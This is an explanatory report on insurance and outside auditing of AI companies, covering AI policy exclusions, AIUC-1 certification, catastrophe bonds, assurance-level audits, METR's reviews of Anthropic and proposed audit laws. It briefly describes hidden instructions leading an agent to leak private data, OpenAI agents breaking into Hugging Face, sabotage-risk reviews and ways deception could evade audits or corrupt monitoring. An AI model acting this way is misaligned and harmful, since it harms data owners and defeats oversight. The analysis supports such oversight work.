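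Some insurers are reducing AI coverage in less visible ways. The law firm Fenwick warns that they are narrowing cyber, technology, directors' and employment policies separately, often by revising a definition, which may leave a loss covered by none of the four. Others still cover AI losses but cap the payout at a small fraction of the policy's overall limit. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

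John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). Brokers benefit from policies that are easy to sell, but the contractor's estimate suggests that Doyle is right.

### How widely insurers have adopted them

Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, searched state records and found 4,078 filings of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none a year earlier. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. The count includes each state's filings separately, so one insurer that files the same form in 40 states can account for 40 of them.

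A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG filed for one but said it had no current plans to use it. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, lists Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway among the other large insurers that had filed by April. The article's title refers to policies, but its figure of 2,369 counts filings. A Verisk vice president who helped write the forms told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

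Regulators have done little to stop the exclusions. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests for them. Competition may do more, since customers can move to an insurer that still covers AI.

Insurers are reacting mainly to losses they expect. The number of American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, which sells AI insurance. But in December 2025 the investment research firm Evercore ISI saw no sign of insurance claims from language models' mistakes, Reinsurance News reported. Publicly known losses also vary too much for insurers to base a price on them. Air Canada had to pay C$812 after its chatbot misled a passenger, while the AI developer Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

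An exclusion applies to careful and careless users of AI alike, so neither can earn a discount by being more careful. It removes the moral hazard that comes with cover, but not the carelessness of judgment-proof firms, which have too few assets to pay the damages they might owe.

CSIS fears that companies will avoid AI if they can't insure it, but this is still a forecast. In a survey that Rosanes cites, 38% of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI in 2026, up from 17% the year before, although many may not have known about the exclusions.

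### Policies that cover AI

The policies written for AI are small and mostly new. Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) are managing general agents, which design and sell policies while other insurers supply most or all of the money for claims. Munich Re is one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers). The table draws on CSIS and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

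| Seller | Typical buyer | What the policy covers | Limit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (since 2018) | A company that guarantees its AI system's performance | Payments owed when the system misses its target | Set for each guarantee |
| Armilla (2025) | A business that sells or uses AI | Errors, poor performance, regulatory violations | $25m |
| Testudo (2026) | A medium or large business that uses generative AI | Lawsuits over that use | No more than $50m |
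| AIUC (2025) | A company with AI agents | False output, copyright claims, data leaks, agent failures | $50m |

Munich Re's policy comes closest to the fuel-tank insurance that reduced leaks in Michigan, because the insurer can measure what it is covering. For example, if a company promises lenders that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent mortgage applications and it catches only 90%, the company owes the lenders compensation and Munich Re pays it. CSIS reports that Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance. This kind of insurance requires a narrow task and an agreed way to score performance on it.

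Larger insurers have also added AI to existing policies. CFC did so across seven product lines in June 2026. AXA XL has covered some generative AI risks in its cyber policy since 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models. A business that only uses ChatGPT doesn't qualify, though it may have a greater need for cover because it can't inspect the model.

In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for insurance that explicitly covers generative AI. Buyers may not do what they say in a survey, and a policy that charges for AI cover may cost much more than an extra 10%.

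Many small businesses may also struggle to replace the coverage that an exclusion removes. Rosanes reported in August that no admitted product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, filled the gap. By contrast, when ISO dealt with cyber risk in its standard forms, businesses could already buy separate cyber policies.

### Which harms insurers will accept

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each pair, three people judged whether public documents described the threat as covered or excluded, or left this unclear. The results fall into four tiers.

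| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Covered by name | False output, copyright infringement, biased decisions, a model that becomes less accurate over time |
| Unclear | Staff using AI tools without permission; attacks that run up a company's computing bill |
| Excluded | Many of the same harms, under policies with an AI exclusion |
| Beyond ordinary insurance | One model's failure harming thousands of businesses at once |

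A harm can belong to more than one tier, because one policy may exclude what another covers. For example, a design firm's professional policy might exclude errors in AI-generated drawings, while a specialist insurer's policy covers false output.

The last tier includes two other cases. One is a company that lies about its use of AI, since liability insurance has never covered deliberate deception. The other is an AI agent that can access private data, reads material from strangers and can send messages out. Hidden instructions in that material can make the agent leak the data. Leung and colleagues advise removing one of the three features before considering insurance.

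They regard the failure of a widely used model as the only new kind of problem for insurers, because it would produce thousands of claims at once. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that AIUC has published a scenario in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. Reaching that figure would take 2,000 customers each claiming a full limit of $50 million. No product in Leung and colleagues' sample covers an insurer against so many claims at once.

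The map overstates how generous cover is. Of the 461 pairs that the documents addressed, Leung and colleagues counted 243 as covered, 127 as unclear and 91 as excluded. But they counted a harm as covered if the seller's marketing named it, and they warn that far fewer would count as covered based on the contracts alone. The count also gives a start-up's policy the same weight as a standard form that millions of businesses might hold.

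In October 2025, the insurance industry's Geneva Association published a much bleaker analysis of ordinary business insurance. It compared 14 AI risks with eight common types of policy, before the ISO exclusions took effect. Cover was available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for 9 and excluded for the other 90.

What insurers cover doesn't closely match the record of incidents either. A companion study by Leung's group matched the threats to 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products covered a model's gradual loss of accuracy, which appeared in none of the incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. However, gradual loss of accuracy rarely makes the news, so public incident records probably understate that risk.

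### From an audit to a price

The clearest route from an audit to an AI policy is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that AIUC launched in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. According to accounts from the Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, and two of its auditors, Schellman and Sensiba, certification works roughly as follows:

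1. The company chooses which agents to certify, usually starting with the riskiest.
2. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's policies, documents and safeguards, and help the company fix them.
3. An outside auditor examines how the company runs the agent, including its code, settings and logs.
4. AIUC subjects the agent to thousands of adversarial prompts, which are attempts to make it misbehave, and issues a certificate if the results are good enough.
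5. AIUC repeats its tests of the agent every quarter.

The assessment typically takes four to eight weeks. Testing the agent itself improves on the questionnaires that many cyber insurers relied on. Quarterly tests are also more frequent than most audits, though a company that changes its model the day after a test could hold an outdated certificate for almost three months.

The audit result's effect on insurance is much harder to see. Leung and colleagues describe AIUC's policy as tied to the audit. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout and AIUC co-founders Dattani and Kvist argue that AI vendors need insurance to win business customers and must adopt insurers' safeguards to get it. On their account, an audit can decide whether a company gets insurance. They also write that audits drive prices, but they give no figures, and there appears to be no public schedule showing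 how much a good result lowers the premium or raises the coverage limit.

No public data show that audited buyers pay less or suffer fewer losses. Leung and colleagues found that none of the AI policies in their sample had a published claims history. Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years, and Munich Re doesn't publish losses for its AI policies separately.

AIUC could publish its prices at any time, but evidence on losses will take longer. If 2% of uncertified companies made a claim each year and certification halved that rate, an insurer would need about 2,300 certified and 2,300 uncertified companies to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. If AIUC insures only certified agents, it won't have uncertified customers for comparison. Even with both groups, companies that seek certification may be more careful to begin with.

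AIUC promotes the standard, helps companies meet it, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It loses an insurance customer when a company fails the tests, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Outside auditors such as BSI, the British standards body, check the company's controls, but this doesn't make AIUC's own tests independent.

The standard's promoters argue that insurance solves this problem. The podcast episode *AIUC-1*, in which Dattani and a guest from Schellman discuss the standard, says insurance-backed testing gives the tester "skin in the game". The same reasoning favoured insurers' inspectors over auditors hired by a chemical plant. But AIUC is a managing general agent, so the insurers behind it would bear most or all of a $50 million loss, while AIUC would lose future business and perhaps part of its commission. Its incentive to test strictly therefore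 depends on how closely those insurers watch it and how much of its income depends on claims, and those terms aren't public.

### How frontier developers insure themselves

A limit of $25 million or $50 million may be enough for many businesses that use AI, but it is far too low for a frontier developer. Developers' contracts also leave much of the risk with customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a model whose bad advice leads to a $5 million claim, the hospital can recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. The main exception is copyright, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promise to protect their customers against claims.

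These contracts don't bind outsiders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the two companies had no contract with each other. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for the community's defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote its report. A victim's own insurance may not help either, because a cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor might leave out a rogue AI agent. Some security chiefs have been advised to check their policies for this definition.

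OpenAI has bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report citing people familiar with the policy. Anthropic agreed to pay a copyright settlement five times that size from its own funds. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that the insurance market doesn't yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers.

Both developers have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are in-house insurers of the kind Google and Microsoft already use. Anthropic has also reportedly considered using investors' money to pay future settlements. Neither option would involve an outside insurer with a reason to inspect the developer.

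Even a willing insurer would struggle to judge the most capable models. In June, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers couldn't evaluate them because developers restricted access and the models had become too capable for the public tests. It said insurers had to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A developer could solve part of this problem by giving an insurer's experts private access. The terms of OpenAI's insurance are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any insurer has asked for such access or whether the premium depends on safety.

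### Catastrophe bonds

Investors already help insure against hurricanes and earthquakes by buying catastrophe bonds. They put up money in advance, receive high interest, and lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds too, but nobody has issued one for AI risk yet.

Suppose investors put $100 million into a separate company set up for the bond, which holds the money in safe assets. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year, or $2 million. Investors want much more than that because nobody can estimate the risk well, so the developer would pay them $10 million to $14 million a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would raise about $350 million to $500 million.

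Because investors pay in upfront, the money is available even if the developer goes bankrupt. But $500 million is only a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement, and five developers would have to share it. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. That would still be a small part of AIUC's $100 billion scenario.

Under the proposal, an independent index would also score each developer's safety practices, and developers with better scores would pay investors less. If a good score cut a developer's rate from 14% to 10%, it would save $4 million a year on $100 million of cover, or $40 million on $1 billion. The smaller saving would hardly change the plans of a company that already spends hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance, as frontier developers do according to AI Frontiers. The larger one is more likely to matter.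 The index would depend on the same outside audits as any other risk-based price, so a lenient auditor would let careless developers buy cover cheaply.

A bond also needs a trigger, the event that makes investors pay. Each of the options that AI Frontiers considers has a serious weakness:

- A court award is accurate but could take years.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a set amount, would allow quick payment. But it might happen without much harm, or not happen in a real disaster.
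- Total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments over whose model was at fault, but a careful developer's bond could then pay out because of a careless one.

Leung and colleagues think AI catastrophe bonds don't exist because there is no accepted trigger. They expect simpler arrangements to come first, such as insurance pools owned by groups of similar companies. Even with a measurable trigger, if the developer keeps the only records of what its model did, investors would need an outsider to check them.

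Another reason for investors to hesitate is that an AI disaster might bring down the stock market, which hurricanes don't usually do. Holders of these bonds could then lose money on their shares at the same time. AI Frontiers suggests that they could hedge by betting against technology stocks, though that would reduce their return.

A developer that issued such a bond voluntarily would pay five to seven times its expected loss, which makes sense only if it greatly fears a large claim. AI Frontiers argues that if investors refused to buy at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk of catastrophe is higher than developers or regulators assume. Their refusal might also mean that they didn't trust the trigger, or couldn't tell a safe developer from a dangerous one.

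## What outside inspections of AI companies have shown

An insurer or investor who can't rely on a developer's own records has to send an inspector, who can establish only as much as the developer's access allows. Brundage and colleagues sort audits of frontier developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on the developer's word.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can still miss |
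|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; practice that differs from the paperwork; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1m or more | Some of the system's inner workings, training logs, records of computing use, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
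| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The full inner workings of every model; any process, decision or relevant employee | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

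After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After an AAL-2 audit, the auditor could report having rerun the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. Ruling out an undisclosed large training run with much confidence would require an AAL-3 audit.

A developer that publishes a good safety policy but doesn't follow it could well pass an AAL-1 audit, because auditors at that level mostly accept the company's account of itself. AAL-2 is the first level designed to catch that kind of sloppiness, so it is probably the minimum an insurer needs before offering a discount. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle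 of the year, and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest.

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, but even several million dollars a year is a small expense for a frontier developer. Finding auditors is harder. Most outside evaluators get the same access as any customer, and the few who get more depend on the company's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors in tiers, letting a lead auditor hire specialists in fields such as security or biology, and creating a body to audit the auditors. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments or sell AI insurance, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. The paper nonetheless openly acknowledges how much a cheap audit misses.

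### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model test measures what one model can do or tends to do. Someone auditing the company also needs to know what other models it has, who can use them, how well it secures them, and how managers respond to bad test results. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when an audit is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company as a whole.

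This error can happen in several ways. A developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while its staff use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. The public service may be secure while the model weights sit on a poorly protected server, where a thief could take them and run the model without safeguards. A developer might pass a test and then give the model a new tool or loosen a filter. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may still carry it out when other software splits the request into smaller tasks.

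Most outside inspections so far have tested models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests frontier models before their release. These tests can show whether a model is good at hacking, but not whether its developer keeps its promises about internal use. Outsiders have inspected the companies themselves much less often, and the best-documented examples all involve one evaluator and one developer.

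### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. METR says it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that these companies have given it free access to their models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

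METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have been mixed. In March 2026, METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear. Two months later, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of AI automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about model use, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

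Anthropic then gave METR more access, whereas an auditor in Gujarat who reported bad news could expect to lose the client. This is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and can stop inviting them.

The most thorough of these inspections ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, when METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster progress leaves less time to find problems in each new model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

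METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an internal index of test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

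METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. At the bottom of the range, there would be hardly any acceleration, so the finding is an expert judgment based on a lot of data, not a precise measurement.

### What the August report left out

Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more tentative private version. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

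The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty, so the public sentence was defensible, but it left readers more reassured than Anthropic's own staff were. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

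Nobody could have found this discrepancy by testing a model or reading the public report. It is the clearest example so far of deep access revealing something new about a frontier developer. However, the discrepancy was between two versions of a document, and METR had been given both. An inspector would find it much harder to detect something the company was trying to hide.

METR's assessment also took a lot of expert time. Two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours, on one question at one company. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in took about 144 hours. Four assessments a year as long as METR's at each of five frontier developers would take 22,000 hours, the work of about a dozen full-time experts. Full AAL-2 audits would take more, because they would cover misuse, accidents, security and social harms, and METR's question is only a small part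 of that.

In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, and it also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees got company equipment and desks, while Anthropic kept the power to require redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Outsiders can't repeat an analysis without seeing the data. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, commented that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

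### What a reader can infer from redactions

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

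Milgrom's reasoning that readers should be suspicious of whatever a company hides does not apply here, because METR saw the hidden material before reaching its conclusion. For example, if an inspector scores all ten parts of a developer's safety work and reports an average of 50, readers should believe 50 even if the developer blacks out every individual score.

Because of the redactions, readers cannot check METR's reasoning. METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert might have settled on 1.3 from the same data. For now, confidence in the finding depends mostly on METR's reputation.

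Readers can infer little from the redactions about how dangerous Anthropic is. Both a safe company and a reckless one would want to remove details of how AI speeds up research, because those details would help a competitor whether they were reassuring or alarming. The amount of redaction is also a poor guide, because an inspector who sees more has more that the company might want to remove. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had no redactions, but it was based only on Anthropic's internal report.

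Readers benefit more from knowing whether the missing material affected the conclusions. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, the redactions included longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and Sato, writing for METR, confirmed that they didn't affect its conclusions. For the acceleration study, METR told readers that the missing material did affect the conclusions.

A company's power to veto a review is worse than its power to redact one, because a blocked review might leave no public trace. Anthropic could have stopped Jurkovic and colleagues from publishing anything, though it didn't. If companies used such vetoes, readers would see only the reviews that companies found acceptable, much as a regulator would see only favorable audit reports if chemical plants could choose which ones to submit.

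Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4 because the material was commercially sensitive (White 2026). White said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made those conclusions hard for others to verify. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne 2026).

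The second request is a better test than the first. Anthropic says it made the redactions because publication would help competitors, and a confidential copy would mostly avoid that. If the company refused again, it would need another reason, such as a fear of leaks.

### New York City's hiring audits

The best-documented case of nondisclosure in AI auditing involves employers rather than AI developers. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit online and notify applicants. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use can count as a separate violation.

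In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to applicants at 391 employers. They found audit reports at 18 employers (4.6%) and notices at 13.

An employer with no posted audit may be ignoring the law, but it may also use no hiring software or have a tool that the law doesn't cover. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. An employer whose recruiters give a software score the same weight as other factors could decide that it is exempt, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. The count of audits therefore can't show how many employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

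The number of posted audits is consistent with both widespread evasion and nearly perfect compliance, because exempt employers don't post audits either. If the law covered 40% of the 391 employers, or about 156, then 138 of the 373 without a posted audit (37%) were evading it. If it covered only 5%, or about 20, then just 2 of the 373 were.

Nearly all the audits that employers did post showed impact ratios above 0.8, the level below which American regulators have long seen a warning sign of discrimination. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so if a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but employers with bad results also had a reason to drop the tool, decide that they were exempt, or risk a fine for not posting. The posted audits are therefore a poor guide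 to other hiring tools.

The city did little to find out which explanation was right. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one that wasn't complying, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaint line, and 75% didn't reach the right place. Relying on complaints was bound to be difficult because applicants rarely know what software has scored them.

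The difference between 1 violation and 17 suggests that at least some of the silence was evasion, although the auditors called the violations potential and 32 companies is a small sample. A low-cost improvement would be to require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it is exempt. Failing to file would then be a violation, and the city could check a sample of the statements.

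### Developers that declined outside tests

Very few refusals of outside inspection by frontier developers are documented, and the clearest occurred in a single month. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. American vetting organisations did receive the model, and the institute tested OpenAI's Astra that same week.

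Anthropic may have declined because access to its new model was restricted, so its refusal is weaker evidence that OpenAI was safer that week than a simple reading of the unravelling argument would suggest. The American government had temporarily banned exports of an earlier Mythos model over the summer, and Anthropic said the new one was available only to a set of American organisations while it worked with the government to widen access. Anthropic doesn't seem to have given a specific reason for leaving out the institute.

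Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Its reason was "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The reports said that OpenAI might withhold models, not that it had refused.

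A refusal that a government has requested reveals almost nothing about the developer. If officials ask every American company to decline, high-risk and low-risk companies will decline at about the same rate.

The requests to narrow an inspection are somewhat more informative, because the developers made those choices themselves. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence and withheld it from Parliament. OpenAI restricted the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. These three cases and the two reported refusals all involved the same two companies and occurred in the second half of 2026. Five cases are too few to estimate whether companies that refuse are more dangerous.

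The list is also biased towards companies that usually cooperate. Anthropic's refusal made the news because the company had always agreed before. A developer that never offers its models to outside testers has no access to withdraw, so it may attract no attention. There are probably other refusals that neither side has made public.

Governments reacted to the September refusals, but insurers and customers apparently didn't. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. The Cabinet Office responded mildly, saying that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reportedly lobbied the Americans, and on October 12 he announced that British testing before release would continue (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic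 models before release*, 2026). The Foreign Office repeated this in a written answer on December 3 (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

No insurer has publicly raised a premium, and no major customer has publicly left, because a developer declined or narrowed an outside test. Some may have done so privately, since the terms of developers' insurance are secret. But developers deciding whether to accept an inspection have not yet seen a public example of a refusal costing anyone money. Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

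## Laws and proposals for auditing and insuring AI developers

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year or risk a fine. A stricter bill is before Congress, Connecticut has created a trial of voluntary certification, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. All four arrangements let the developer choose its auditor, but they differ on who must accept inspection, who reads the report and what happens to a developer that refuses.

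### The Illinois law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for these companies. Illinois was the first state to also require an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026).

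The audit requirement applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, the risk that its model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Each year, an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

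An auditor can find that a developer kept its promises without showing that the promises were good enough. Such audits give developers some reason to promise less, because a developer that commits to modest tests and runs them all could pass, while one that commits to demanding tests and misses a few would have to explain the deviations.

The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit that could catch a developer ignoring its own policy would cost $1 million or more, so a developer might pay no more for skipping its first audit than for having it done. The attorney general could perhaps treat the missing audit and the missing report as separate violations, and openly breaking the law would bring bad publicity. Even so, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's yearly revenue.

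The act takes effect in January 2027, and its audits begin a year later. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before then. Customers and insurers would learn something from a developer's decision to volunteer only if it published the result. A developer that kept the trial private could use it to find out which auditor is most lenient before the first compulsory report.

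### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and in September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

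The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts frontier developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. A start-up that earned $100 million last year and spent $3 billion training models would therefore be covered by this bill but not by the Illinois law. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and had almost no revenue would not be subject to the audit requirements in either, even if it had built a dangerous model for its own use.

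The regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That could become a problem if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

Large developers would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. The auditor and the developer couldn't own a stake in each other, and the developer couldn't make the auditor's pay depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but the developer could still hire someone else the next year, so the auditor might fear losing a client, as did the auditors in Gujarat who passed most pollution readings that were over the limit.

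Very large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO would ask whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, including for models that the developer uses only internally. It would work as follows:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any faults.
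3. The IVO has another 7 days to judge whether those plans are good enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a response that includes the IVO's judgment, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Sending the report straight to the regulator fixes a weakness of the chemical-plant scheme, in which a plant could withhold a bad report. The IVO must also describe any important limits on what it saw, so a developer couldn't restrict the inspection to its best work without the regulator knowing. The developer must explain its redactions, and the Under Secretary can read the full report and decide whether the redactions are excessive. Under such a law, officials could have checked the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's published report.

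If an IVO found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend work on the model or restrict its use. A developer that refused to hire an IVO or give it access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is more than a fifth of yearly revenue for a company that barely qualifies as very large, but less than 1% for one with $50 billion in revenue. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which may matter more to the richest developers.

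### What an IVO would have to decide

The bill sets an unusual safety standard, under which an IVO must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, so its expected harm is $20 billion. On a simple reading, the model would meet the standard as long as its expected benefits exceeded $20 billion.

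Accepting more risk for a greater benefit is reasonable, but the people at risk may not be those who benefit. The IVO would also have to forecast a new model's benefits, which takes a different skill from finding its faults, and the developer would probably supply many of the figures. An optimistic sales forecast could therefore make a dangerous model look acceptable.

An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give an IVO a good reason to report every serious fault it finds, even if that annoys its client. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check an earlier finding, though the bill doesn't require a different IVO to carry it out. Of the four changes that made auditors more honest in Gujarat, only such repeat checks have a counterpart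 in the bill, and developers would still choose and pay their IVOs.

A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a model caused a $2 billion cyberattack that injured nobody, the companies it hit couldn't sue the IVO. Immunity may be necessary to attract small specialist firms, since one lawsuit could ruin them, but it leaves the threat of losing a licence as their main incentive to be strict.

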